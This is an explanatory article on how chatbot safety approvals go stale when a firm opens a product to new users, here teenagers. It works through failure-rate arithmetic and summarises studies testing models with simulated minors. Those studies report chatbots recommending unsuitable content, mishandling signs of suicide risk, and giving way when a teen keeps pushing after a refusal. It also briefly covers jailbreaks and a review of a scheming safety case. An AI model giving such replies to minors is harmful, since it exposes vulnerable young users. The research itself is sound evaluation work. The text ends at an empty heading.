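# Stale safety approvals: reusing an old safety review after the users or the risks have changed

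## What a safety approval covers and how it goes out of date

A safety approval is a developer's recorded decision that an AI system is safe enough to release. It is based on a safety review, the testing and judgement that come before the release. Each review covers one version of the system, one set of safeguards, and certain users, uses and conditions, which together make up the approved scope. An approval is stale when the company still relies on it after something in that scope, or in the risks the reviewers weighed, has changed in a way that matters. Chatbot approvals are prone to this because a company can open a chatbot to a whole new group of people by editing a line in its terms of service, without changing the software.

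### From test to sign-off

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests that look only at a model's outputs from tests of what happens when people use the model. Benchmarks are in the first group. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions and grade its answers. CSET's second group includes red teaming, in which people or programs try to draw out harmful behaviour, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

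For a chatbot that people confide in, a benchmark might consist of several hundred messages from users in distress. The testers then need a grading standard, a rule for deciding whether a reply is safe for a given user. They might accept a reply that suggests seeing a doctor, or they might require the number of a crisis line, and the score depends on that choice about as much as on the chatbot.

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the range of a current review. Its tests include difficult prompts, a separate set for users under 18, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), and mental health conversations in which simulated users press the model over several turns.

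Test scores can't decide a safety approval until someone sets a pass mark. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, uses a threshold of 95% for five severe harms. Setting any mark below 100% means judging how many failures are tolerable, which testing alone cannot determine. Someone must then sign off on the approval. OpenAI (2025), in an outline of its safety steps, lists three internal governance bodies under oversight, after the evaluations and guardrails.

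### The approval as a conditional claim

What exactly has the company committed itself to once it signs? Safety engineers have a name for the full written argument, a safety case, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given operational context". The last phrase is easy to skip. With the context written out, an approval amounts to something like this:

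> System S, with safeguards G, poses a risk below threshold T when population P uses it under conditions C, based on the evidence E that the reviewers had at date t.

In symbols, the claim is that R(S, G, P, C) < T, where R is the risk of harm and T is how much risk the company will accept. The risk depends on S, G, P and C. E and t are the grounds for believing the inequality and do not affect the risk. An approval can therefore fail because the inequality becomes false, or because nobody has good reason to believe it any longer, even if it is still true. A system with a stale approval may still be safe, but the company does not know that it is.

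The discussion that follows uses one hypothetical example throughout. A firm builds a companion chatbot, meant mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and sets the minimum age at 18. Adult testers try it, the results clear the threshold, and the firm signs the approval. A year later, the firm lowers the minimum age to 13. It runs no new evaluation for minors (people under 18) and cites the existing approval when anyone asks about safety. The model, the filters and the paperwork are the same as before, and only P has changed.

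### How a change in each term undoes the claim

Engineers notice changes to S most readily, though not always. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. Developers keep changing an AI system through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), retraining, new data and access to new tools, and each change can invalidate earlier evidence. A companion chatbot becomes a different S if it gains long-term memory or starts sending the first message of the day, even if its product name stays the same.

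Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it did not release a separate model. The product consists of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort messages by type) that OpenAI switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute had run a set of teen tests on ChatGPT in July and early August, and after the launch it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of account. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse. Other changes to ChatGPT in the same weeks may have contributed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new mode. It still shows why a company cannot assume that old test results remain valid after a change to the safeguards, even one meant to make the product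 safer.

The constructed example concerns P, the term reviewers can most easily take for granted, because the people who try the system during testing are whoever the company recruited. CSET cites an uplift study by the research organisation RAND on planning biological attacks, in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. Planning an attack is very different from seeking companionship, but the study is a clear case of a test result that depended more on the users than on the software.

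Conditions can change even when the person and the account stay the same. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) describes a school that approves a chatbot for practising vocabulary. At home, the same account allows unrestricted roleplay and personal conversation. A pupil finishes a maths exercise, asks why a friend has stopped speaking to them, and the conversation moves on to feeling left out. The school didn't approve that use, but the parents may well think it did.

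Even the threshold, a number the company chose for itself, can go out of date, because the company chose it with particular users in mind. Suppose the firm in the example accepted one harmful reply in every thousand conversations with adults. That rate may not be acceptable with 13-year-olds, and the law may require a stricter limit. If T ought to fall when P changes, a chatbot that behaves identically with both groups could pass for one and fail for the other.

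That leaves the evidence and its date. Most measures in a safety test are proxies for the real risk, as CSET points out, and a proxy can lose its value. Benchmark questions stay fixed, and a model trained on them will score better than it should. People invent jailbreaks that no tester could have tried at date t. Researchers may find that something the reviewers graded as harmless does harm over months of use. All of this belongs to the risk environment, the things outside the system that affect how much harm it can do, and it can change while S, G, P and C stay the same. For this reason, the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case want developers to state and justify how long a safety case remains valid, and to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

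A stale approval is still an accurate record of the tests and their scores. Not every change makes an approval stale: a thousand more adult customers much like the ones in the test would not, and neither would a new colour scheme. The definition of a stale approval therefore depends heavily on the words "in a way that matters", which a company will be tempted to interpret in its own favour by treating important changes as minor.

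### Staleness and two other faults

A stale approval was sound when it was signed. If the firm in the example tested properly with adults, its approval is still good for adults. The firm lacks evidence about the new users, and the remedy is to gather it.

Some reviews are inadequate from the start, rather than becoming so after a later change. The safety case that the external reviewers examined argues that Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six people spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months. They found no definition of severe harm, and no account of whether "the system" meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The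 reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in a release decision or had written it as research. If an approval had been based on it, nobody could have determined later whether a new group of users fell outside its scope, or whether the approval had gone stale, because these terms were undefined.

A new model plainly needs its own review. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, again has sections on the main safety tests, including the one for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers similar topics for an October update to two other models. A new model's name or number prompts people to ask for test results, but lowering the age limit changes neither the name nor the number.

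It is not always clear whether an approval has gone stale or was inadequate from the start, and the constructed example is a borderline case. If the firm had good reason to expect minors to get past the age limit of 18, a review with only adults was already too narrow when it was signed, and lowering the limit only made that fault worse. Whether the firm had good reason to expect this depends on how minors actually respond to age limits.

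### Companion chatbots and the minors who use them

The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes companion chatbots as systems that start conversations, remember earlier ones, build a continuing "relationship" and present themselves as near-persons, often with a name, a face and a voice. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media, uses a wider definition that includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support. Under that definition, a general chatbot can become a companion through use alone, without the company deciding to make it one.

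Most minors in the United States and Britain have now used a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had done so, based on a survey in autumn 2025. The share was 67% among those aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a figure of 90% from a survey of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. In Britain, eight in ten children and two thirds of adults have used chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of the British children who use chatbots do so daily.

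How many turn to chatbots for company is far less certain, with estimates ranging from just under 3% to 72%. The higher figure comes from the 2025 survey behind Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions*. The lower one comes from English research on mental health support, described in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026).

| Source | Group | What they reported | Share |
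|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | US, 13–17 | Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| NPR | US pupils, 9–17 | Use chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when distressed | Nearly two thirds |
| Common Sense Media | US users of AI, 9–17 | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Have had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
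| Pew Research Center | US, 13–17 | Have got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Children of the Digital Age | UK chatbot users, 8–17 | Use chatbots for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Have used chatbots for mental health support | Nearly 3% |

Wording probably accounts for much of the spread. In the survey with the 72% figure, the instructions to teenagers excluded homework helpers and voice assistants, but the description of a companion, which Robb reproduces in a presentation, included chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". Plenty of people do that with an ordinary chatbot. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi similarly notes in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* that the numbers may be somewhat too high if teenagers counted any chatbot. It seems safer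 to treat 72% as an upper limit. Even by the lower American figures, roughly one teenager in eight has gone to a chatbot for emotional support.

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used one, including 36% of nine-year-olds. The user population, meaning the people who actually use a system, is therefore wider than the terms of service allow. A firm that lowers its age limit from 18 to 13 should expect to gain users aged 13 to 17 and many who are younger.

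## Why an adult test result does not give the risk for teenagers

The firm in the running example tested its companion chatbot on adults and measured the share of conversations in which the chatbot gave a harmful reply. That share is an average over whatever the adult testers chose to talk about, so other people would have got a different result from the same chatbot.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

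Suppose the firm sorts its test conversations into types, so that each conversation belongs to exactly one type. Let q(k) be the share of all conversations that are of type k, and f(k) the share of type-k conversations in which the chatbot fails. Failures of type k then make up q(k) × f(k) of all conversations, and adding these products together gives the overall failure rate F:

> F = Σ q(k) × f(k), summed over every type k

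Software engineers have long used sums like this. They use the term "operational profile" for a list of what people ask a program to do and how often they ask for each thing. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a failure rate therefore has to be stated for specific users. Two people can run the same program and face different chances of failure, because one enters the inputs that trigger a fault much more often than the other.

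Zhao cites two reading tests on which OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. Using a simple weighted average, a user who brings nine easier tasks for every harder one would see a success rate of about 87%, and a user with the reverse mix would see about 59%. Both figures are equally valid for GPT-4o because its success rate depends on the mix of tasks.

In an older case, about a third of the faults that engineers observed in nine large IBM software products each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every fifty years. But the 5,000-year figure depends on how IBM's customers used the products, and customers who used them differently might have run into the same fault every month.

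The values of f have to come from conversations that resemble ordinary use. A red team deliberately looks for failures, so its success rate shows the firm where the weak points are but very little about how often customers will encounter them.

### What changes when teenagers replace adults

Teenagers will probably have a different mix of conversations with a chatbot than adults do. They use chatbots for schoolwork, emotional support and rehearsing difficult conversations, according to *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of surveys. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents and parents chose between a relational chatbot, which talks like a friend, and a transparent one, which is open about being a machine. The adolescents favoured the relational chatbot slightly more than the parents did.

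Records of real use also suggest that one group's conversations are a poor guide to another's. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries to OpenAI's models, and grouped the users by when they first appeared and how much they wrote. They trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. On average, an AI judge preferred the replies of a model trained on the second group's own prompts 88% of the time. They did not group users by age, and they measured the general quality of replies, so the result shows how much groups of users can differ but not how much teenagers differ from adults.

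The chatbot may also respond differently to teenagers and adults within a single type of conversation. An adult and a 14-year-old who both feel hopeless will seldom say so in the same words, and language models are sensitive to wording. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in their formatting. These differences could make the chatbot's answers safer or riskier for teenagers than for adults. For example, it might answer more carefully if the user mentions school.

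The grading standard can also be different for teenagers. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), its models should take extra care with users aged 13 to 17 on subjects including romantic or sexualised role-play, self-harm, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The same flirtatious reply can therefore pass when the user is 30 and fail when the user is 14. Other facts about the user can change the standard too. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) graded 18 widely used models by standards that depend on the user's profile, and the models did badly.

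With u for the group of users, the sum becomes:

> F(u) = Σ q_u(k) × f_u(k)

The mix is q_u. Behaviour and grading are both part of f_u, because a failure is a chatbot reply to group u that is unsafe by the standard for that group.

F counts every failure once. A tactless remark about someone's taste in music and a reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves each add one to the total, which is a poor basis for a safety decision. Risk needs a separate weight, s_u(k), for how much harm a failure of type k does:

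> R(u) = Σ q_u(k) × f_u(k) × s_u(k)

The weight also depends on u, because the same bad advice may harm a 13-year-old more than an adult. The weight should stay separate from the grading standard, which determines only whether a reply fails. Zhao also wants severity kept visible, and warns that a low average failure rate does not by itself establish safety.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation and are not estimates for any real product. The firm's adult testers spend 90% of their conversations on everyday chat, 9% on romantic role-play and 1% on distress. The chatbot fails in 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% of these conversations, respectively. For teenagers, the mix is 80%, 15% and 5%. The middle column of results below shows the effect of changing only the mix. In the last column, the replies are also judged by a standard for minors, under which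 60% of the role-play replies are failures.

| Conversation type | Adults | Teenagers, adult standard | Teenagers, standard for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 90% × 0.1% = 0.090% | 80% × 0.1% = 0.080% | 80% × 0.1% = 0.080% |
| Romantic role-play | 9% × 0.5% = 0.045% | 15% × 0.5% = 0.075% | 15% × 60% = 9.000% |
| Distress | 1% × 4% = 0.040% | 5% × 4% = 0.200% | 5% × 4% = 0.200% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.175% | 0.355% | 9.280% |

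The new mix of topics doubles the failure rate, and the new standard then raises it to about 53 times the adult rate, even though the chatbot's replies have not changed. If the teenagers had talked about the same things as the adults, the new standard alone would have raised the rate to 5.53%, about 32 times the adult rate.

The size of the changed standard's effect depends entirely on the 60% figure, but the standard can outweigh the changed mix at far lower values. The changed mix adds 0.18 percentage points to the failure rate. The changed standard would add as much if it raised the failure rate in role-play from 0.5% to just 1.7%. A firm that sells romantic role-play to adults would need an unusually lenient standard for minors to stay below 1.7%.

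The comparison changes if some failures do more harm than others. Suppose that a failure in a distress conversation does 20 times the harm of any other failure. Counted in ordinary failures per thousand conversations, the risk is then about 9 for adults, 42 for teenagers under the adult standard and 131 for teenagers under the standard for minors. The total risk rises by a factor of 14 instead of 53, and the changed mix of conversations accounts for a larger share of the increase. If a distress failure did more than about 56 times the harm of an ordinary one, the changed mix would add more risk than the changed standard. The firm therefore needs a judgement about harm, as well as its test results, to decide which change matters more.

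These are also rates per conversation. At a failure rate of 0.355%, a teenager who has one conversation a day would have about a 73% chance of experiencing at least one failure within a year. This assumes that conversations are independent, which they won't be, since a chatbot that mishandles a person's distress once may well do so again. The calculation still shows that a rate that looks negligible in a test report can make a failure likely for a regular user.

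### Reweighting the adult results

The firm might hope to correct its adult results by arithmetic, and if only the mix differs, it can. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift: the cases come in different proportions in the two populations, but any given case has the same chance of each outcome in both. The correction multiplies each old result by an importance weight, the share of such cases in the new population divided by their share in the old one:

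> w(k) = q_teen(k) / q_adult(k)

In the example, the weights are 80/90 (about 0.89) for everyday chat, 15/9 (about 1.67) for role-play, and 5 for distress. If the firm counts each adult distress conversation five times and applies the other two weights in the same way, the adult data give 0.355%, the correct figure for teenagers under the adult standard.

Medical statisticians call this problem transportability. According to *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021), researchers can estimate many common measures of a model's performance in a new population from outcomes in the old population and only descriptions of the cases in the new one. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) does this for a model that predicts lung cancer diagnoses. It uses results from a screening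 trial, and a national health survey that describes everyone in the United States eligible for screening, to estimate how well the model would work for that wider group. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) deals with cases where privacy rules leave only summary statistics about the new population. The firm would be in much the same position if it had a survey of what teenagers use chatbots for but none of their conversations.

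This requires two conditions, which Morrison and colleagues state formally. Every case that can occur in the new population must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. It must also have some chance of appearing in the old data, a condition called overlap or positivity.

The condition about outcomes fails if either the chatbot's behaviour or the grading standard changes. Reweighting raises the firm's estimated failure rate from 0.175% to only 0.355%, but the failure rate under the standard for minors is 26 times higher than the reweighted estimate.

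Overlap fails where the adult tests contain nothing like the new conversations. For example, a 14-year-old might ask the chatbot to help keep something dangerous secret from a parent. If no adult tester ever had such a conversation, the weight is a positive share divided by zero, and there is no old result to multiply by it. Zhao writes that weighting "cannot replace observations from excluded regions".

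Broad labels can hide the fact that the adult test lacks the kinds of conversations teenagers have. The firm may have plenty of adult conversations labelled "distress", but if these are about divorce and debt while the teenagers' are about bullying and exams, a weight of 5 only counts the divorce and debt conversations five times. The types have to be narrow enough that two conversations of the same type carry the same risk, but as they get narrower, more of them will contain no adult conversations.

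Without overlap, the firm can still calculate limits on the failure rate for teenagers. Suppose it had tested no distress conversations, which make up 5% of teenagers' conversations. Under the adult standard, the other two types contribute 0.155 percentage points to the rate, and distress conversations could add between 0 and 5 percentage points. The rate is therefore between 0.155% and 5.155%, a range too wide to justify approving a release.

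Testing only a few conversations of one type is nearly as bad as testing none. A thousand test conversations in the adult mix include about ten on distress, yet distress accounts for more than half of the teenagers' 0.355% failure rate. If the true failure rate on distress is 4%, ten conversations will show no failures about two-thirds of the time. The firm would then multiply zero by five to adjust for teenagers and conclude that conversations about distress are safe.

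Real conversations do not come sorted into three types, so the firm would have to estimate the weights from their wording. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* that weights can become unstable with such data. They combine the weights with a second model that predicts how people would rate each reply, based partly on scores from an AI judge told to rate as a person of a given age or background would. The estimate is reliable if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. The method still assumes that the same kind of rater gives the same reply the same rating in both populations, so it cannot correct for a kind of rater or conversation that the old data provide no basis for judging.

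### What a clean test shows

Even if the firm's adult test found no failures, zero failures in a limited number of tests does not mean zero risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, about reported series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. They gave a simple formula, usually called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, provided n is larger than 30.

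If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, because a chatbot with a higher rate would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. The firm can't say that the rate is zero, because the chatbot in the example, which fails adults 0.175% of the time, would pass all 300 tests more often than not.

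*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model fails none of 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. Keeping the chance of a false pass below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, but nearly 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Related prompts provide less evidence than independent ones. If testers write 300 prompts as thirty families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the usual correction counts them as about 158 independent prompts and raises the upper limit from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

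More tests of the same kind tighten the limit only for the population that the firm sampled. In an extreme case that Kaur describes, all the harm occurs in kinds of conversation that the test almost never samples but that make up nearly all real use. The test can then find no harm even though nearly every real conversation goes wrong. Drug safety specialists therefore apply the rule to subgroups too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can calculate a separate upper limit for each age group from the number of patients in it. The firm tested no teenagers, so the rule gives no limit for them.

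Even if teenagers differed from adults only in their mix of conversations, the firm could not apply its 1% figure to them. Three hundred tests in the adult mix include about three on distress. If all three are clean, the failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 63% by the exact formula (3/n does not work for so few tests). Adults have these conversations 1% of the time, so a 63% failure rate there would add only about 0.6 percentage points to their overall rate. Teenagers have them 5% of the time in the example, so their overall failure rate would be more than 3%.

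The limit on the failure rate also depends on the grading standard. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who counts borderline replies as harmful, measures a higher rate of harm even when the model hasn't changed. Three hundred clean results under the adult standard therefore set no limit on the failure rate under a standard for minors.

### Regrading old transcripts

The firm has the transcripts, so it can at least rescore the old replies under the new standard. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, though on health and money questions and without teenagers. An AI judge scored the safety of answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. It scored each answer twice, once for a generic user and once with a profile of a particular person. With the profile, the average score for highly vulnerable people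 fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The study did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Regrading takes little work. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced grading policies for teenagers, written as prompts for an AI classifier that anyone can download. Developers can run these policies, one of which covers romantic or violent role-play, on stored conversations. OpenAI calls them a starting point that developers should adapt to their own products. In the worked example, regrading would raise the failure rate for the adult transcripts from 0.175% to 5.53%, and reweighting for the teenagers' mix would bring it to 9.28%. The two corrections together give the right answer there only because the example assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way with both groups.

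Regrading the transcripts cannot test that assumption, because they contain what adults wrote and how the chatbot answered them. The chatbot might have answered a teenager's first message differently. Kempermann and colleagues found a similar effect in a second experiment, where the prompts revealed up to five facts about the user. The models gave new answers, and the scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4. Regrading the original answers would have missed that improvement. It would also miss a decline if a chatbot does worse when it is given more information about a user.

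The gap between adults' and teenagers' conversations widens as they go on. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that past conversations alone cannot show how users will produce their next inputs. Those inputs may depend on the users' own choices, the model's replies and the design of the interface. Someone using a companion chatbot may write hundreds of messages, each partly a response to the last reply. By the tenth exchange, an adult's transcript may have little in common with a teenager's.

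Regrading the old role-play replies is therefore much more useful for ruling out a release than for supporting one. If more than half of them fail the standard for minors, the firm has good reason not to open the chatbot to 13-year-olds in its present form. But the firm would still have no evidence from conversations with teenagers even if nearly all the replies passed.

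## What tests with child and teenage users have found

A company has to hold new conversations to learn how its chatbot answers minors, because its old transcripts come only from chats with adults. Several research groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, nearly always with a researcher or another AI model playing the young user. The best-controlled experiments keep the question the same and change only the information the model has about the person asking.

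### The same question with and without the child's age

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a set of 500 questions that a child aged 7 to 11 might ask, with fifty in each of ten categories such as self-harm, bullying, online privacy and ordinary curiosity. The researchers tested 13 models with three versions of the questions. The first version gave no sign that the user was a child. For example, one question asked whether it is okay to lie to make someone happy. The second added a detail that implied the user was a child, in this case a school friend's funny drawing. The third used the plain question again but stated the child's age in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything.

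Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, language a child can follow, emotional support and sensible limits. It applied a child's standard even when the model answering had no reason to think the user was a child. The first condition therefore resembles regrading adult transcripts. The third shows how answers change once the model knows the user is a child, which regrading leaves out.

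When nothing indicated that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. A hint raised the score by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised it by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, reached 4.98.

Most of the poor answers were unsuitable for a child without being dangerous. Without hints that the user was a child, the judge marked 88% of replies as wrong for the child's stage of development and 80% as doing too little to protect the child. It marked 13.5% as escalating the situation inappropriately or enabling something harmful, and hints reduced that share only to 10.2%. Hints also raised the share of replies with a factual error from 3.4% to 7.6%, perhaps because a simplified explanation is easier to get wrong.

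Some of the failures would look like good advice in a test designed for adult users. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm. About a quarter sent the child to an unsuitable parent or relative, and only 31% clearly recommended an adult who had no part in the problem.

Stating the user's age in one sentence improved all 13 models without retraining, which is good evidence for adapting existing models. A company that opens an adult chatbot to minors may therefore not need a new model. Training can also help. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers that had earned full marks. Three people then compared its replies to 90 questions with those of the much larger Qwen-3.6-27B, and preferred the small model in 162 of 270 judgements and Qwen in 98.

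These results don't make the adult approval valid for children, because a chatbot with new instructions or new training is no longer the system that the adult testers tried. The sentence also works only if the company knows the user's age and passes it to the model. Qwen's score of 4.98 out of 5 is so close to the maximum that KIDBench can't show whether Qwen's answers to children are good or excellent.

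### Requests that sound harmless

Telling a model the user's age helps less when nothing in the request sounds risky. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager, then sent 43 requests with an obvious link to a recognised harm, such as which e-cigarette to buy first, and 75 requests for film or television recommendations. An AI judge decided whether each reply suited someone aged 13 to 17. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers added the word "explicit" to the film and television requests.

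| Model | Unsuitable replies, harm-related requests | Unsuitable replies, film and TV requests | Same film and TV requests with "explicit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-12B | 11.6% | 85.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.7% | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 11.6% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5% | 94.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18.6% | 33.3% | 90.7% |

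All six models did worse on the harmless-sounding requests, by between 14.7 and 80 percentage points. The smallest gap, for Gemini-3-Flash, could be due to chance with this number of requests.

Misra and colleagues ran the second experiment because the two groups differ in subject as well as vocabulary. They changed only one word or phrase in each request, so that "a good movie" became "an explicit movie". With "explicit" or "naughty" in the request, five of the six models gave fewer unsuitable replies, even though a teenager asking for an explicit film ought to be the harder case. The falls were as large as 57.3 points, largely because the models started to refuse. The falls for Claude-Haiku-4.5, of about 15 points, may be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini declined to suggest explicit films to a teenager and offered *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* instead. It could therefore suggest suitable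 films, but often didn't when the request was ordinary.

Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsuitable replies rose instead, from 33.3% to 90.7% with "explicit" and to 100% with "vulgar". It may have followed the request more literally. As Misra and colleagues acknowledge, the new word changes what the user is asking for, so the different request may explain part of the shift in every model.

In two of the open models, they also copied the internal activity that the changed word produced in one version of a prompt into the other version, one layer at a time. This changed the rate of unsuitable replies only when done in the early layers, which earlier research associates more with recognising words than with reasoning about a situation. That suggests the safeguard depends heavily on vocabulary.

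The failure rate is 80%, but the harm in each case is usually small, so in the risk formula f is high and s is low. The judge failed any reply that recommended a title rated R or TV-MA, and a 17-year-old can watch an R-rated film in an American cinema without an adult. The more serious implication is for how companies choose their test questions, because Qwen3.5-27B would have received a perfect score for teenagers on a test with only the 43 harm-related requests.

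### Teenagers who push back

Both of these experiments mostly grade single replies, while people use companion chatbots in long exchanges. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations of up to 20 exchanges each, with an AI model playing the teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which draws on 106 written cases covering urgent danger, health advice, and identity and relationships. The researchers reached the chatbots through developer interfaces, so they tested the models without the extra filters and settings of a consumer app.

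They ran the cases once with no added instructions and once with a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for users under 18. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, refuse romantic role-play, discourage emotional dependence and direct the user to trusted people. Across 22 safety criteria, the failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. It fell for every chatbot, but with the prompt it still ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Because the prompt combined the age with detailed instructions, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

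Those totals are higher than the failure rate for a single conversation would be, because each case had several versions and Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any of them. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair, since they used the same rule in both.

The prompt worked best on behaviour that it named. Failures over emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures over romantic or sexual limits fell from 26% to 5%. But many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. The prompt did not improve how the chatbots handled indirect signs of suicide risk, which they mishandled 52% of the time with or without it. A chatbot has to recognise these signs before it can act on them, which takes more understanding of the user than following an instruction to avoid romance.

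Models often fail even when they recognize the risk. Many of these models write out some reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues had an AI model read it. When the reasoning didn't mention the risk, 66% of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for every step the criterion required, 58% still failed. When it included a full plan, 14% failed. These numbers are rough because saved reasoning may omit part of what shaped the reply, and the risks that models notice may be easier to handle.

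The study tested how a teenager's reaction to a refusal affects what the chatbot does next. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it in different ways, including one in which the teenager accepted the limit and one in which the teenager kept asking and used emotional pressure. Without the teen prompt, pushing back raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points for both mental health diagnoses and help with substance misuse. With the prompt, the rise for mental health diagnoses was still about 10 points. A test with adults doesn't measure this effect unless the adults happened to push back in the same way.

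Two other tests also found that answers get worse when the user persists. Arif and colleagues had an AI model play a child who asked four follow-up questions. Stating the child's age raised the quality of the answers but did not slow their decline over the conversation. The decline came mainly from blunt refusals and a loss of emotional support, not from a general increase in harmful content. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 715 single requests and 100 four-turn conversations set in China. GLM-4-32B scored best of 13 models in the conversations overall, but it made the risk worse in six of the ten where the user built up a relationship and then appealed to loyalty or secrecy. Ten conversations is a small sample, but companion chatbots invite this kind of appeal.

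Wang and colleagues also found that each of the 13 models partly or clearly facilitated the risk more than half the time on requests about meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. Arranging to meet someone from the internet is ordinary for an adult, so here too a good result for adults may hide a poor one for minors.

### Companion chatbots in a health emergency

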